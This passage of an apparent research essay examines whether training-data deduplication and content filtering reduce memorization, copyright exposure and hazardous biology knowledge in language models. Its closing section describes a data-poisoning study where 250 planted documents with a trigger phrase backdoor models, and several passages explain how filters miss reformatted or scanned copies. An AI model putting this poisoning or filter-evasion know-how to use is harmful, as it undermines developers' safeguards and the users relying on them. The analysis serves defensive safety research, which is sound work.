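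The Delhi High Court ruled on a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe it as India's first decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement, and call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. The distinction between memory and retrieval also matters for leakage tests, because a chatbot with web search can reproduce an article it has just looked up without having memorized it. Deduplicating the training data would not prevent this.

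Duplication can also affect how much a developer is blamed. Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may be less willing to protect developers whose training choices are known to increase memorization, such as deliberately duplicating particular books. This could apply to a developer that repeats its best-rated documents, if copyrighted books are among them. Deduplication records could help a developer show that it took care, but they would need to include any copies it added back afterwards.

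## Dangerous technical knowledge

Copyright protects the wording of a text, but dangerous technical knowledge does harm through its content. Someone who wants to misuse biology doesn't need a paper word for word if a model can explain it correctly. This suggests that deduplication does little to reduce the danger:

1. The harm comes from knowledge that people can use, and the exact wording rarely matters.
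2. Models learn such knowledge from many documents that express it in different words.
3. Deduplication keeps at least one copy of each document.
4. Deduplication therefore limits recitation more than knowledge.

A long computer program is useful only if nearly every token is right, so learning it is much the same as memorizing its exact text. Deduplication can help if the training data contains many copies of such a text. But a model can state most facts and explanations in different words, as the Hubble models did with personal details they had learned from paraphrases. Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the information in it.

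### How many documents a model needs to learn a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how factual recall depends on the training data. For each question in a quiz dataset, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

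To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions with few, because the original model had already done badly on those.

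Later work confirms the trend. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models on invented facts, which they could not have learned elsewhere, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a model was trained on a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in many languages, starting early in training.

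However, models can still learn facts that are rare in their training data. According to *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 documents. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured a fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views and estimated how popular it must be before a model usually gets it right. This threshold was generally lower for larger models, so a large model may learn a fact that appears in too few documents for a small model to learn.

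These results mean that deduplication could somewhat reduce a model's knowledge. Suppose 40 differently worded documents state a fact and each appears 25 times in the training data. Deduplication cuts the total from 1,000 documents to 40. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, so this cut would lower accuracy by about 14 points if copies helped as much as independent documents. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the Hubble results suggest that models can learn facts better from varied wording than from exact copies. If each of the 40 documents appears only once, deduplication removes none of them.

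Deduplication could also increase a model's dangerous technical knowledge. If a developer keeps the training budget fixed, as in the Pythia experiment, the model trains more often on documents that were never duplicated, which may include specialized papers.

### What the missing experiment would show

A search found no study that trained models with and without deduplication and compared their hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues did not examine what kind of content deduplication removed, or whether removing it affected a model's ability to answer factual questions from memory.

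A direct test would need four models, each trained on a different version of the same corpus: unmodified, deduplicated, content-filtered, and both deduplicated and filtered. Researchers could then use questions to test what each model knows and extraction tests to measure how much text it recites. If the argument above is right, deduplication alone would reduce extraction of heavily copied papers but have little effect on how well the model answers the questions.

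Some developers already treat the two risks separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicates to reduce memorization and separately filtering for personal data and not-safe-for-work content. It leaves more specific detection of individual harms to future filtering.

### Deep Ignorance

Deduplication leaves one copy of a hazardous document, while a content filter removes every copy it recognizes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filters on weapons-related biology, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous information. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific text.

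The first filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers. The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. The weak version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it removed these documents only if a trained classifier also flagged them. Every setup added less than 1% to the computation.

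The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Some of its questions are easy to guess, so they removed 405 that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second test, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers without showing it the options. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Filter | Documents removed, main and final stage | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
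|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% and 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 8.42% and 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 8.42% and 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The model did no better than guessing after strong filtering when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice test, the filter removed only about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing, but some of the remaining advantage may come from clues in the options rather than knowledge. General performance hardly changed, although the blocklist also removed a lot of harmless text. In one evaluation, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target.

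The unfiltered model is the closest available evidence on deduplication. Its web text came from a version of the DataComp-LM corpus that the company Zyphra had deduplicated, but the model still scored well above chance, so deduplication was not enough to keep this knowledge out. The study had no model trained on the original web text, so it can't show whether deduplication lowered the score.

Another limit of filtering, which deduplication shares, is that a model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore use dangerous information that its training data never contained.

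### How complete and lasting filtering is

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because the models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. Rathi, who is affiliated with Anthropic, and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens. Removing documents left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation, and removing tokens lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000.

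A token filter can catch a medical sentence in an unrelated page, much as a string search finds repeated passages that a document search misses. Token and document filters both became more effective as the models grew. But when the researchers deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few samples a filter misses.

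In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories stayed in the data. Their alternative uses flagged text to train only a small, dedicated set of parameters, then sets those parameters to zero. Spanish text that the labels had missed also tended to affect mainly those parameters, so the method tolerated labeling errors better than filtering.

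Researchers disagree about how long the effect of filtering lasts if someone trains the model further. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to bring a filtered 1-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise found that relatively little further training could reverse the effect of filtering in models of protein sequences.

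The first two results probably differ partly because they come from different kinds of measurement. A model's loss on medical papers can fall as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary, while *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts. The models in *DETER* were also smaller and had much less training. Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by adding training steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions on some of the removed documents. Reaching the same loss then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as without those steps.

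### Removing every copy in a cluster

Deduplication can help a filter by identifying which documents are copies. If the filter or an expert flags one copy, the developer can remove every copy instead of keeping one. I found no published test of this, but simple arithmetic shows when it should help.

Suppose a hazardous paper has 100 copies, the search for duplicates finds all of them, and the filter misses 2% of hazardous documents. The table gives the chance that at least one copy stays in the training data.

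| Procedure | Filter's errors are independent for each copy | Filter makes the same decision on every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter every copy, without deduplication | 87% | 2% |
| Keep one copy at random, then filter it | 2% | 2% |
| Remove all the copies if the filter flags any | Practically zero | 2% |

A filter normally flags either all identical copies of a text or none of them, so removing a whole cluster when one copy is flagged helps mainly when the copies differ, as when one lacks the paragraph with the terms that trigger the filter. The developer should run the filter before discarding any copies, because deduplication might otherwise keep only the copy that the filter misses.

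This rule also causes more false alarms. If a harmless article has 10 copies and the filter has an independent 5% chance of flagging each, there is a 40% chance that it flags at least one and the rule deletes them all. Chained clusters would make this worse because the rule would also delete unrelated documents. A developer could limit the damage by asking an expert to review clusters in which the filter flags only some copies.

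**Copies in other formats.** A copy in another format can escape both the blocklist filter and the removal of flagged clusters. Suppose a scan misreads 2% of characters at random. Each 20-character term then has about a one in three chance of containing an error, and a blocklist that needs exact matches would miss it. If the filter requires two intact terms to flag a document, a short page with three such terms has a 26% chance of passing, while a long paper with ten has only about a 0.04% chance. The same errors can keep MinHash from placing the scan in the paper's cluster, in which case flagging the clean copy doesn't remove the scan.

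O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers may not recognize the same knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a language model rewrite papers in these forms and added the results to the classifier's training data. These rewrites don't contain real scanning or transcription errors, so a developer should also test a filter on actual scans and transcripts.

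A scanned copy that the filter misses usually adds little to what the model learns if many other documents contain the same information. It matters more if the filter has removed every other source, because the model can then learn the information only from that scan.

### Why 250 poisoned documents can be enough

A data poisoning study suggests that even a very small share of the training data can matter. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there to change how a model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but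 the attack failed with 100.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Wei and colleagues found that the effect of a fixed number of copies depends on the size of the corpus. Both results can hold, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the experiments differ.

Souly and colleagues gave larger models more data, while Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on different amounts. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual data, and the attack still worked about equally well.

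Poisoning and memorization also differ in what the model has to learn. All the poisoned documents teach one simple rule, and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the rest of the training data does little to weaken that rule. To memorize a passage, the model must store a long series of specific tokens, many of which follow words that continue differently in other documents.

The number of copies also affects whether a test can detect dilution. Testing whether an attack works won't reveal dilution if the model has seen far more examples than it needs to learn the attack. The Hubble membership test reached a similar ceiling at 256 copies, so dilution was much easier to detect at lower copy counts. Both studies also show that later training can weaken what a model has learned. In the poisoning study, the effect declined when the researchers continued training on clean data.

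Deduplication would not stop this attack. Each poisoned document combined the trigger with a different excerpt of ordinary text and different random gibberish, so the documents share too little text for a standard search to match them.

The poisoning study tested simple behaviors, so 250 documents may not be enough to teach a model dangerous science. But the study shows why the percentage of hazardous documents a filter catches can mislead. A filter that catches 98% of them misses 200 out of 10,000, but 2,000 out of 100,000. If the number of documents needed to learn a fact stays constant or falls as models grow, a filter that worked for a small model could fail for a larger one trained on more data. Developers should therefore estimate both the share of hazardous documents a filter catches and the number it misses.
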